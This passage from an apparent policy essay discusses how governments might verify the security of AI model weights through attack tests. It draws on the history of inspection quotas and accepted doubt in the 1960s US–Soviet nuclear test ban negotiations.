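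The combination that leaves 24% is better than two neutral teams because the neutral team can find paths that the replica lacks, and the rival's experts can find harder paths that the neutral team misses. The rival never touches the working site, but it does learn the design. If it reported only half of what it found, the figure for everyone else would be 31%. This arrangement would suit a published design best, since the rival would have less to learn.

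Past practice tends to support letting the rival do the checking. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found that treaties between two states relied on the two sides' own inspectors 95% of the time. But this is a weak precedent for attack tests. Americans watched trucks leave a Soviet missile factory for 13 years without learning how to steal a missile, whereas an attack test could teach the rival how to steal the weights.

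### How much doubt governments have accepted

None of the figures in the table is close to zero, so a government would have to decide how much doubt to accept. The United States and the Soviet Union argued over that question when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. Earthquake sensors could not always tell an underground explosion from a natural tremor, so the Americans wanted to inspect some suspicious sites, but the Soviets regarded inspectors as spies.

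In 1960 the Americans suggested 20 inspections a year and the Soviets three, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. By early 1963 the American figure was seven and the Soviet figure two or three. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that neither final number came from a seismologist. Each reflected a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

In the *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, the chief American negotiator, William Foster, doubted that any exact formula connected the number of inspections with the other factors, and said that political judgement came into it. His one practical argument against three inspections a year was that a state would have to save one until nearly the end of the year, leaving only two for the rest.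 The Soviets replied that Washington had already halved its own demand, so the old figure could never have had any foundation.

Foster also told the CIA's director, John McCone, that he expected 40 or 50 unexplained tremors a year and that intelligence might rule out up to half of them, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the File* (1963). He thought six inspections would be acceptable. The Soviets could probably hide one small test or perhaps a few, but not a series large enough to be useful.

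Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, listed four things that all had to go right for an inspection to prove that a test had taken place. The network had to detect the explosion, the Americans had to distinguish it from other tremors, the search area had to include the test site, and the inspectors had to find proof there. Chances of, say, 90%, 10%, 60% and 60% would multiply to about 3%. In *Memorandum from Col. Smith to Gen. Taylor, February 18*, Smith used figures from a Pentagon paper to calculate the overall chance. He got 1 in 100 with five inspections a year and fairly conservative assumptions, and 3 in 100 with six inspections and fairly liberal ones. Smith thought an unpoliced moratorium, with America ready to resume testing, would be better than a badly inspected ban that made everyone complacent.

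McNamara nevertheless told Kennedy that month that six, or eight to ten, inspections would be enough to rule out a significant test, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963). McCone disagreed, arguing that the Soviets could carry out a series of tests in different places without being caught. In March, Kennedy said in *The President's News Conference* (1963) that he would accept only a treaty that gave assurance of detecting a series of underground tests, which is easier than detecting each one. If Smith's 3% applied separately to each explosion, the chance of catching at least one in a series of ten would be only 26%, so Kennedy's standard made sense only if intelligence could direct inspectors to the right tremors.

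Testing the defences also gives the attacker practice. A country can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, and in 1961 American scientists wanted to set off such explosions to see whether they could still detect them. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, March 2*, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, admits that the Soviets might object, with some justice, that the explosions would teach the Americans how to evade the nuclear test ban.

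A compromise of about 30 inspections over seven years seems to have been on offer in April 1963, according to *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report on Papers Past that relied on unnamed sources. In July Khrushchev withdrew his offer to allow inspections. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain then banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. They left out underground tests because they could not check for them without inspectors. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

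Foster's reasoning applies less well to model weights for two reasons. First, Foster could tolerate one hidden explosion because only a series would have mattered, whereas one successful theft gives away the whole model. Second, a small chance of exposure can deter a government from cheating, but it does nothing to secure an account the host has forgotten.

Daley expects the same politics to return with AI. Fear of spying would limit what monitors may see, and opponents of an agreement would use the remaining doubt to demand more access. He recommends testing verification methods against threats both sides have agreed on beforehand, having independent groups repeat the tests, and publishing the range of uncertainty with the conclusions. For weight security, that would mean choosing the acceptable chance that a path to the weights remains, whether 10% or 30%, before anyone sees a result. Governments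 could also copy the 1963 solution and limit the promise to a few purpose-built sites that they can test well, leaving out ordinary commercial models.
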